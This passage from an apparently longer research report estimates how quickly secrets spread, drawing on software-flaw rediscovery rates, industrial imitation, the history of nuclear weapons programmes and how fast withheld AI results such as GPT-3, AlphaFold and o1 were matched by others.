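The studies counted different things. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws held by professionals who wanted to keep them secret and had little use for a flaw that others would soon find. Their count also missed rediscoveries that were kept secret. Herr and his colleagues studied flaws in popular products that many people were searching, often with similar tools and for a cash reward. Their count included duplicate reports that would never have become public separately.

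Both half-lives are less certain than they look. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a flaw stays out of public view for 6.9 years on average, but a constant rate of 5.7% a year would make that average about 17 years. At a constant rate, an average of 6.9 years means a half-life of just under five years, so 12 years is probably too long even for their own collection.

The estimated half-life for reported flaws may also be too long. In the Android data, 13.9% of flaws had a second discoverer within 60 days and 20% within 90 days, but only just over 21% within 120 days. The share likely levelled off because makers repair reported flaws, after which nobody can rediscover them. If so, the annual figure reflects only a few months of searching, and a flaw that stayed open all year would face a higher risk of rediscovery. But the flaws rediscovered early may have been the easiest to find, in which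 case the risk is lower for the rest.

| Evidence | Chance of rediscovery per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Patented inventions (Clancy's rough estimate) | 0.8% | 86 years |
| Ordinary scientific papers (Clancy) | 2–3% | 23–34 years |
| Privately held software flaws (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.7% | 12 years |
| Important ideas (Clancy's illustration) | 10% | 6.6 years |
| Reported software flaws (Herr, Schneier and Morris) | 15–20% | 3–4 years |

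All the software figures come from a time when people did the searching, with simpler tools than they have now. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan described a small test of how AI might change this. He had found a flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and tested whether OpenAI's o3 could find it too. The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts when given only the few thousand lines of relevant code, and in 1 of 100 when given several times as much. It also found a different flaw that Heelan had not known about.

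Attempts are cheap, so someone could make many of them. At a success rate of 8%, 50 attempts would have about a 98% chance of finding the flaw if the attempts were independent. Someone would still have to choose the right code and sort the real flaw from the false alarms, which outnumbered the correct answers. Heelan's test covered a single flaw, and much stronger models have appeared since.

Two months later, Google announced in *A summer of security* (2025) that its AI system Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that until then only attackers had known about. The discovery ended the attackers' exclusive knowledge of the flaw, but it was not wholly independent, because Google already had intelligence that attackers were preparing to use such a flaw.

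AI also weakens the assumption that searchers work independently. Two groups that run the same model on the same code will tend to find the same flaws, even without contact. That makes duplicate discoveries more common than the number of searchers alone would suggest. The half-lives from 2017 are therefore probably too long for flaws that current models can find, but two cases are too few to estimate by how much.

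A secret discovery can also get out without being rediscovered. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Microsoft learned of the flaw only when the agency warned that it had lost control of its tools. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's program for exploiting the flaw. The next month, other attackers used the program in WannaCry, malicious software that disabled computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

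The rates for leaks and rediscovery add together, as the rates for several searchers do. Suppose a secret would have a half-life of 12 years if rediscovery were the only risk, and five years if leaks were the only risk. With both risks, its half-life is about three and a half years. Preventing rediscovery entirely would raise that only to five.

### Leakage and imitation in industry

Companies lose most of their secrets without anybody rediscovering them. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. The information spread when employees changed jobs, engineers at different firms talked, and suppliers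 and customers passed it on. Rivals also read patents and took products apart.

Competitors would therefore typically learn of a three-year project before it was half finished. The figures are based on what firms believed their rivals knew, and a firm may be slow to notice a leak or suspect one that never happened.

A rival can know how a product works and still be unable to make it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products, mostly from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator. This was often because the innovator had production know-how that was hard to acquire, much as Collins found with lasers.

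Patents raised the cost of imitation but seldom prevented it, and rivals had imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Assuming a constant hazard of imitation, half would have been imitated within about three years. Mansfield's two surveys are roughly consistent. If a product took three years to develop, and a rival who knows the details starts work a year after the launch, the rival needs about two more years, so the original firm has the market to itself for about three.

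Some of this delay would occur even without secrecy, because published science also takes time to reach the people who use it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) used millions of papers from American universities and large companies to measure how long after publication a paper was most likely to be cited. The peak came after about three years when one university cited another, 3.3 years when one company cited another, and 4.8 years for the same companies' patents. It came after 1.8 years when researchers cited work from their own university, although they could presumably have heard about that work long before it was published. Much of that lag is probably the time it took to publish the later paper. A rival would therefore need some time to use a discovery even if its holder disclosed everything immediately.

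Commercial leads became much shorter over the twentieth century. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986* (2001), Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort measured how long 46 major new products were on the market before competitors began to enter. That time fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the change largely to the greater mobility of skilled workers and the faster spread of technical knowledge, which made it cheaper for latecomers to catch up. However, some of the 33 years probably passed while companies that could already make a product waited for its market to become large enough to be worth entering, and even the 3.4 years may overstate how long rivals needed to learn to make the product.

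## How much does it help to know that something can be done?

A company that sees a rival's new product on sale learns that it can be made. It may also obtain a description of the product or hire someone who worked on it. In industry these three aids (an existence proof, documents and experienced people) tend to come together, so it is hard to tell how much each one helps. Their effects are easier to separate in the case of nuclear weapons, because every country after the United States knew that a bomb could work, but only some had papers from an earlier programme, and only Britain, as far as anyone knows, had a sizeable group of people who had helped to design one.

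### Who took how long

The starting dates below come from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). Israel has never acknowledged having a weapon, and South Africa built bombs without testing one, so the end date for those two countries is the date of their first usable weapon.

| Country | Start | First test or weapon | Years | Documents from an earlier programme | Veterans of earlier design work |
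|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description | None |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Manual written from memory | More than 20 at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Fragments | None known |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 | 11 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
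| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Pakistan | about 1974 | 1998 | 24 | Reportedly a Chinese design | Uncertain |

Pakistan first tested a nuclear weapon in 1998, 24 years after India's first test. That gap is misleading, because Pakistan could probably build a weapon by the late 1980s and tested only after India tested again in May 1998. North Korea followed with a test in 2006.

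The dates alone do not show that the aids saved any time. The Americans had no help and were the fastest, and France, with neither documents nor veterans, took as long as Britain, which had both. But the starting dates make some countries look faster than they were, because French scientists had worked on reactors for years before 1955 and the Soviet Union had run a small project during the war. The Americans also had a wartime budget, so they could try several routes at once in case some failed.

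### What the first explosion told everyone else

Knowing that something can be done mainly affects whether anyone seriously tries to do it. During the war, British and American physicists were confident that a bomb was feasible, but most of their French, German and Soviet colleagues were not. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the German and Soviet governments doubted until 1945 that the task justified spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme. It also did so out of fear of the United States, and nobody can separate the two reasons. Britain's 1952 test is clearer evidence because it hardly threatened France. The test weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and two years later the French government committed itself to building one.

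Knowing what had worked also saved later builders from paying to develop alternatives in case one failed. The Americans had developed two bomb materials and two designs because they could not be sure that any of them would work. Once the world knew that both materials worked, the Soviet Union could safely concentrate on one at first. This lowers a programme's cost more than it shortens its duration, which may be why the table does not show it.

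The hydrogen bomb allows a slightly better comparison, because every country that built one already had an atomic bomb and the industry behind it. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, partly because its designers doubted for a long time that a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five, France eight and China three, an average of five. This shorter average is consistent with the idea that knowing something can be done helps. However, the comparison includes only one leader, and the followers may have been in more of a hurry. MacKenzie and Spinardi instead interpret the same figures as a sign that moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb depends less on practical skill than building the atomic bomb does.

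### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

American officials overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. Houghton (2014) recounts in *(W)Archives* that at the end of the war, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" do it. They tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the war ended, so the agencies' estimate was about twice the true lag and Groves's was about five times the true lag.

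Groves had taken advice from the companies that built his factories. A senior official at DuPont told him that the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build such a plant, even with the blueprints. But DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, thought they would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the American one, assuming they already had the basic plans. As late as June 1948, Groves told the readers of a popular magazine that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb within a decade even if it had the complete blueprints of the Manhattan Project.

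Houghton blames Groves's mistake on his assumption that the Soviets would do everything the American way. Groves also put almost no value on documents and enormous value on industrial skill. He was clearly wrong about Soviet industry. It is harder to say whether he was wrong about documents, because the Soviets had some without his knowledge.

### A bomb on paper

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn how far newcomers could get using only public knowledge. It asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. Three physicists took part, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the project ran from spring 1964 to April 1967 and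 used about three person-years of work. The supervisors communicated with the team only in writing so they couldn't give away answers through "raised eyebrows".

A Livermore weapons designer later told the team that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. But two reviewers at the laboratory wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted", in a critique quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment*, points out that censors have removed every passage that could settle the disagreement.

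*How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (Nautilus, 2026) reports that David Dobson, one of the three, thought their big advantage over the wartime scientists was that "we knew it could work". But they also had two decades of published physics that the wartime scientists lacked, and Livermore did not run a second team without either advantage for comparison. The team's supervisor said that all three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded.

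A design on paper leaves out nearly all the work of building a bomb. The team estimated in its report that plants to produce the bomb material would cost about $60 million in 1960s money, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. If 300 people worked there for only two years, they would put in 600 person-years, or 200 times the effort that went into the design. The physicists also never had to make parts or work out why one did not fit.

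### The argument that the bomb could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi based their case on this missing practical work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physics was fairly well understood from the start, and much of the unforeseen work was engineering.

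Some of the skill that these people acquired was never written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer programs did not replace judgement, which they had gained by working beside older colleagues and seeing their predictions tested. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a motive to say this, but the minority who favoured a ban did not disagree. Training a good designer took about ten years, and the United States had only about 50 of them at the height of the Cold War, according to Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

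Documents do not carry everything needed to build an atomic bomb, so copying one can still require much of the original work. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, had a description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs, but he later said that it had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work. Officials questioned his request for 70 people, and he eventually needed several times that number.

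Britain had papers and also veterans of Los Alamos, who wrote a working manual from memory in the hope of not having to repeat the work done there. In 1944, planners expected a whole atomic research establishment, including reactors, to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons, and the bomb Britain tested that year differed from the one it had meant to copy.

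Livermore had trouble even though it was inside the United States and had access to the papers at Los Alamos when it opened in 1952. Its first two tests failed in 1953, and it had no success until 1955. However, it had deliberately tried something new, so this case is weaker evidence about copying than the other two.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this record that later builders would have to reinvent the bomb once its designers had died. They thought a halt of about two generations in design and production would be enough to make reinvention necessary, even if the old documents survived. Reinvention would still be possible, but it might take long enough for other countries to notice in time if inspections were thorough.

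### What else could explain the delays

The weakest part of the argument is its use of total time as a measure of how hard the design was. A bomb needs both a design and material, and different people can work on the two at once. To a first approximation,

total time = the longer of (design time, material time)

If making the material takes four years, documents that cut the design time from three years to one don't shorten the project. Carpenter's estimate of four or five years for the plutonium plant would account for the entire Soviet lag, even before allowing for war damage. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognized this problem and declined to estimate how long design takes on its own. The British record gives them some support. The designers changed the bomb as late as mid-1951 and solved serious problems in the final months, so they were not simply waiting for plutonium.

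Differences in staffing also distort the comparison. Britain had about a third as many people working on weapons as Los Alamos had at the end of the war, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff to the project. The British project took a little over twice as long, so it used somewhat less work in total. These are rough staff counts, taken near the end of each project, but they suggest that the manual and the veterans may have saved Britain some effort, even though they did not save it time.

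The first tests also fit the theory poorly. The Soviet, British, French, Chinese and Indian bombs all seem to have worked the first time, which is surprising if their builders lacked an essential skill that only practice could teach. They may have acquired it by testing components for years beforehand, but that would mean a newcomer can learn it without a teacher.

Skill can also come from related work. Carrigan found that nearly all successful nuclear weapons programmes had sent their own scientists abroad for training in their early years, often under the guise of civil nuclear energy, and almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. South Africa, for example, had five laboratory heads who had trained at Argonne, an American research centre. If a halt to weapons work left civil nuclear power running, much of this skill would survive.

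Dennis, a historian writing in the CIA's journal, reached a milder conclusion than MacKenzie and Spinardi. He accepted their account of the Soviet and British cases, but called missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Fogbank, which Americans recovered with few records and almost no veterans, fits that description.

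Dennis also points out that equipment gradually takes over work that once required skill. Biologists once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA reliably, and now they buy a machine. If weapons work stopped for two generations, weapons skills would decay while general-purpose tools improved, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger. Iraq bought machinery but still had no bomb in 1991, about 15 years after it began, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had set it back.

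On balance, the uninvention argument is sound as a claim about delay. A long halt would probably delay later builders by some years, but the nuclear record does not show how many, because in every case the time spent on design cannot be separated from the time spent on materials.

### Small teams with little help

Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, are a better test of what people can do when they know little more than that something is possible, because so many countries have developed them. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now develop a basic model without foreign assistance. More than a dozen countries had done so independently, according to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp. Kemp estimated that a small plant would need a handful of engineers and a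 few dozen technicians (quoted in Milan 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*).

Kemp estimates that countries that developed a simple centrifuge themselves took two years on average, whereas Pakistan, working from plans stolen from a European company, took six. Montgomery explains in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and described a more complicated machine that the company had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped a simpler project of its own to follow the plans.

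Pakistan was building a harder machine than the others, so its four-year delay can't simply be attributed to documents. The two-year average also leaves out countries that never succeeded. Libya had bought designs and parts but got almost nowhere, and Kemp thinks this was because it struggled to run a research programme at all. Still, documents can clearly do harm when they commit a team to someone else's poor choice, particularly if nobody on the team knows why the original designers made it.

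### Silence as a clue

An attempt to hide a capability can attract attention to it. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a university library and noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and he warned Stalin in a letter that April. Soviet intelligence had already learned of the Western research in September 1941.

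Flyorov learned less from the missing papers than he would have from proof that a bomb could work. They were evidence that capable people thought a bomb worth pursuing, three years before anyone knew that it would work. Even that is useful to a rival deciding whether to start. A developer that wants to hide a line of research therefore has to consider what outsiders expect it to publish, because a sudden gap in a busy field is easy to notice.

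Censorship can reveal more than the fact that something can be done. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing a writer's guesses about the hydrogen bomb. The attempt failed, and MacKenzie and Spinardi note that it drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of the guesses. Before that, readers had no way of knowing which guesses were right.

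### Which of these aids matter for software

Anyone who has a computer program can copy it exactly, which nobody can do with a bomb. The Soviet designers found minor differences between their bomb and the American original, and the British had to settle for a different design. A copied program runs the same way as the original on suitable hardware, even if its new owner has no idea how it works. If the weights of an AI model leak, the recipient needs no documents or project veterans, and the reconstruction lag is roughly the time needed to download the file and find computers to run it.

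When the weights stay secret and a follower has to train a new model, documents are more useful than they were to bomb-makers, provided that they include the code. A computer can run source code as written, so the code leaves fewer gaps for a skilled person to fill. A research paper in ordinary prose is closer to what Fuchs gave the Soviets. Experienced people are still useful because they remember which approaches failed and can tell when a result looks wrong. The weapons designers likewise said that, even with excellent programs, they needed people who knew when to distrust the output.

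Existence proofs are just as useful in software. Once OpenAI had released o1, other developers knew that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense, and they could compare their own attempts with a working example. They also had a great advantage over bomb builders because they could run small trials cheaply and see the results within hours or days. But an existence proof could not give them computing power, which limits followers in AI much as the supply of bomb material limited the followers of the Manhattan Project.

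## How quickly have others reproduced AI results whose makers withheld them?

AI developers often announce a result but withhold the model weights, training code, data or method that others would need to repeat it. Rivals still learn from the announcement that the result is possible, so the time they take to match it is a measure of informed replication, not of rediscovery from scratch. In the best-known cases since 2019, the first match or near-match usually came four to eight months after the announcement. A match that outsiders could download sometimes took far longer.

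### GPT-2 and the students

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict the next word of a text) that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for releasing only a much smaller version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released the model in stages. It put out four versions, in February, May, August and November, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and watched for misuse between releases. OpenAI published a paper on the method but not its training code or data.

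Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had taught himself machine learning, trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2 that spring. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it. The cost was low because Google had donated most of the computing power. He planned to release the model on 1 July, but other researchers talked him out of it.

Leahy's model turned out to be worse than GPT-2. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Leahy's model scored 43.8 and GPT-2 scored 18.7. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the scores were 109 and 8.6. Leahy explained in *Addendum* that he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but had guessed some of the training settings wrong. Errors in his evaluation had hidden the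 gap until OpenAI helped him measure it.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, came much closer. They had no experience with language models either, but they could adapt the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group. In August 2019 they released a full-size model whose perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Their write-up, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again donated.

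An openly released model therefore matched GPT-2 after about six months, and OpenAI released its own full model some ten weeks later. Other groups had replicated GPT-2 earlier, and OpenAI disclosed that same August that it had spoken with more than five of them. The staged release lasted as long as it did partly because these groups chose not to publish. When the staged release ended, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat.

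### GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI published a detailed description of the design and training settings of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the weights and training code, and sold access to the model over the internet.

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how the capability spread, using case studies based on public documents and exchanges with about 30 experts. Most of its estimates come with a 90% interval, a range that Cottier thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

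DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 appeared, but did not announce it for another year. Companies in South Korea, Israel and China announced models of similar scale from May 2021 onwards, but none released the weights. In May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3 with the same number of parameters, though researchers had to apply for the weights.

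Both lags are longer if measured from when the result was first achieved. Cottier guessed that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and then delayed the paper by about four months, partly to postpone wide access. By that estimate, DeepMind's lag was 14 months and Meta's was 31.

Meta's copy was much cheaper than the original, by Cottier's estimates:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
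| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| Total computing cost, including trials | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Meta also had access to published research and free software that OpenAI had lacked.

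A further saving came too late for Meta. The number of operations C needed to train a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and used 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier applied their formula and found that a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens should perform as well as GPT-3 for about 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third of the original compute.

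### What held the followers back

Computing power was the main obstacle, and skill came second. Cottier estimated that a typical project of this kind spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries (90% interval 3 to 81). He also thought money and skill could partly replace each other. With a computing budget of $2 million, only the three to seven best laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because they wasted so little. With $10 million, four people would have been enough if they had two years of experience with large models between them.

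Google and DeepMind already had the computers and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but according to Cottier, they lacked the insight that simply making language models bigger would improve them so reliably. A former Google engineer told him that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources to build GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that she was unsure it would have been a priority. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up the developers who followed, ahead of donated computing power and free software. The excitement took off when people with access to the commercial service started posting what the model could do, rather than when the paper came out.

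Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research behind it, someone else would have taken six months (range 1 to 18) to discover either an equally capable model or the underlying rule about scale. This estimate is a judgement with little support. One of his methods for dating when GPT-3 was "due" gave a date only two months after the real one, and another gave a date two years after.

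Six months also looks short for a finished model. Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's work by six months. If so, DeepMind would have needed about 13 months to finish Gopher without that knowledge, although another company might have been faster. Somebody could have found the rule about scale sooner, since that requires training only a series of smaller models.

### Copies, improvements and cascades

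Cottier used "replication" more narrowly than this report does. In his sense, a developer replicates a model by training a new one from scratch with an identical design and getting within 2% of the original's performance on the same benchmarks. In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and produces something comparable or better. In the two years between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, he found no replications of GPT-3 but counted nine other models in its class, all from incremental research. He knew of only two projects that had set out to copy GPT-3 itself.

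He also described a "diffusion cascade", in which things useful for building a model, such as datasets, smaller models, software tools and details of method, spread first and make the model itself easier to reproduce. The reproduction of GPT-2 contributed to such a cascade. Gokaslan and Cohen had to assemble their own training data because OpenAI had withheld its dataset, and they published the result as OpenWebText. It was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). The chip company Nvidia published code for training a larger model of GPT-2's type, and Meta later built OPT-175B with a descendant of that code.

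A developer can slow the spread of a capability by withholding more, but the delay depends on who is trying to reproduce it. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, Meta would have saved two weeks (one to six weeks) and EleutherAI, a volunteer group, two months (one to six months). OpenAI did publish its training settings, which probably saved followers about 8% of their total computing cost.

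### Volunteers who stopped short

EleutherAI was the other group that tried to copy GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that Leahy founded it with two others in July 2020 and that most of its early members were software engineers and hobbyists. They worked unpaid on a public chat server. They released a series of increasingly large models, each the largest public English model of its kind at the time, ending in February 2022 with GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters. EleutherAI (2022) described a year of debugging and waiting for chips during a worldwide shortage. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the computers for free.

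GPT-NeoX-20B used between a sixth and a third of GPT-3's training compute and performed clearly worse. EleutherAI was short of computing power, but the member who did most of the work estimated only a 40% to 50% chance that the group would have matched GPT-3 with more chips. The group also stopped partly by choice. It had aimed to give the public access to large models when almost none were available, and by its own account, its focus broadened as access improved. Once Meta and others were releasing models of GPT-3's size, training another would have achieved little.

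The 23 months therefore reflect willingness as well as ability. Google could have built a model like GPT-3 earlier but did not try, and the companies that did build one had commercial reasons to keep the weights private. If a few of them had wanted an open copy, it could have existed a year sooner.

### AlphaFold

Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, which biologists need to know to understand how proteins work. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict these shapes by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined the method at the contest's conference but published no paper or code.

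A university team led from Seattle started from that outline and tried many ways of filling in the rest. Its program, RoseTTAFold, was making predictions in a public test by May 2021, after less than six months. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) reported accuracy "approaching" AlphaFold 2's. The team suspected that its limited hardware was one reason for the remaining gap. The paper came out in July 2021, on the same day DeepMind published its full method.

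DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021 without the code for training it, so nobody else could retrain it for new purposes. A project called OpenFold provided training code by June 2022, eleven months later. It needed millions of dollars' worth of computing power and got it from drug companies, which did not want to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

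In May 2024 DeepMind published a paper describing AlphaFold 3 in detail but withheld the code. Scientists could make ten predictions a day on a website, but not for new drug-like molecules. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes a protest letter in which researchers complained that this made it impossible to test one of the paper's central claims. In November 2024 DeepMind let academics download the code (Callaway, 2024, *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*).

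By then there were several imitations. One, Boltz-1, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that same month and was free for anyone to use, including companies. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from its published description and then changed what they could improve. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* reports the same level of accuracy for about a quarter of the training compute. OpenFold's version took almost a year longer, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* (2025).

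### Images, reasoning and olympiad mathematics

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022 but withheld the model's weights. Four and a half months later, the company Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which made comparable pictures and had cost roughly $600,000 to train. Stable Diffusion's designers had published its underlying method in December 2021, so much of the work was done before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Stability AI had meant to offer the model through a hosted service first and release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

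OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without disclosing its method, and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a description of its own method 130 days later. R1 scored 79.8% on a demanding American mathematics contest, and o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek later said the reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the final training run of the base model. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

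In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Google DeepMind announced the same score, enough for a gold medal, two days later. Neither company had copied the other, so this was simultaneous discovery of the kind Merton described.

Within days of the contest, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that they had also solved five problems using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model Google was already selling. Their procedure made the model check and correct its own proofs. If their report is right, part of the withheld capability was available but unused in a public product. The first open-weight model to reach the gold standard, DeepSeekMath-V2, followed in November 2025, again after 4.3 months.

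### The cases side by side

All lags in the table run from the public announcement. The last two rows are censored cases.

| Result | Withheld | Matched by | Lag | Cost of the match | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Feb 2019 | Largest weights, code, data | Brown students, Aug 2019 | 6 months | $50,000 | Similar on most datasets |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Weights, code, data | DeepMind's Gopher, Dec 2020 (closed) | 7 months | – | Better |
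| GPT-3, May 2020 | Weights, code, data | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | $1.7 million final run | About 2% lower on benchmarks; disputed |
| AlphaFold 2, Nov 2020 | All but an outline | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7½ months | – | Close, not equal |
| AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | Training code | OpenFold, June 2022 | 11 months | Millions of dollars for the whole project | Equal |
| DALL-E 2, Apr 2022 | Weights, code | Stable Diffusion, Aug 2022 | 4½ months | $600,000 | Comparable, different design |
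| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Weights, code | Boltz-1, Nov 2024 | 6 months | A quarter of the compute | Equal on many tests |
| o1, Sept 2024 | Weights, code, data, method | DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 | 4.3 months | $294,000 plus base model | Equal in mathematics and coding |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Model and method | DeepSeekMath-V2, Nov 2025 | 4.3 months | – | Five of six problems, like the original |
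| AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, May 2024 | Weights, code | Nobody, in studies from 2026 | Over 19 months | – | Rivals well behind |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | Weights, method | No Chinese model by July 2026 | Over 3 months | – | Still behind on a combined index |

Like lists of famous discoveries, the table over-represents problems that many capable people were working on, so the typical lag across all AI results is probably longer.

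### When a claimed match fails

A model can equal another on the benchmarks its developers choose to report and still be worse to use. OPT-175B is the clearest example. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which just met Cottier's threshold, but people who worked with both models complained that OPT was much worse in practice. When readers pointed this out, Cottier replied that he would probably no longer count it as a successful replication. Without OPT, a reasonable date for the first open equal of GPT-3 is February 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Using that date lengthens the lag to 33 months.

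A reproduction can also match the original on most of a task but not all of it. Boltz-1 reached AlphaFold 3's level on a wide range of structures, but *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, from 2026, rates even its improved successor, Boltz-2, slightly below AlphaFold 3. The gap is widest for antibodies, proteins that recognise germs and are of great interest to drug companies. In a benchmark reported in *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target in 47.9% of cases, significantly ahead of the other models tested. The reconstruction lag for AlphaFold 3 is therefore six months or at least nineteen, depending on the use.

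Olympiad results are also open to doubt because the solutions go online after the contest, and a model tested later may have seen them in training. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran their models within days of the contest, but DeepSeek's result came four months later.

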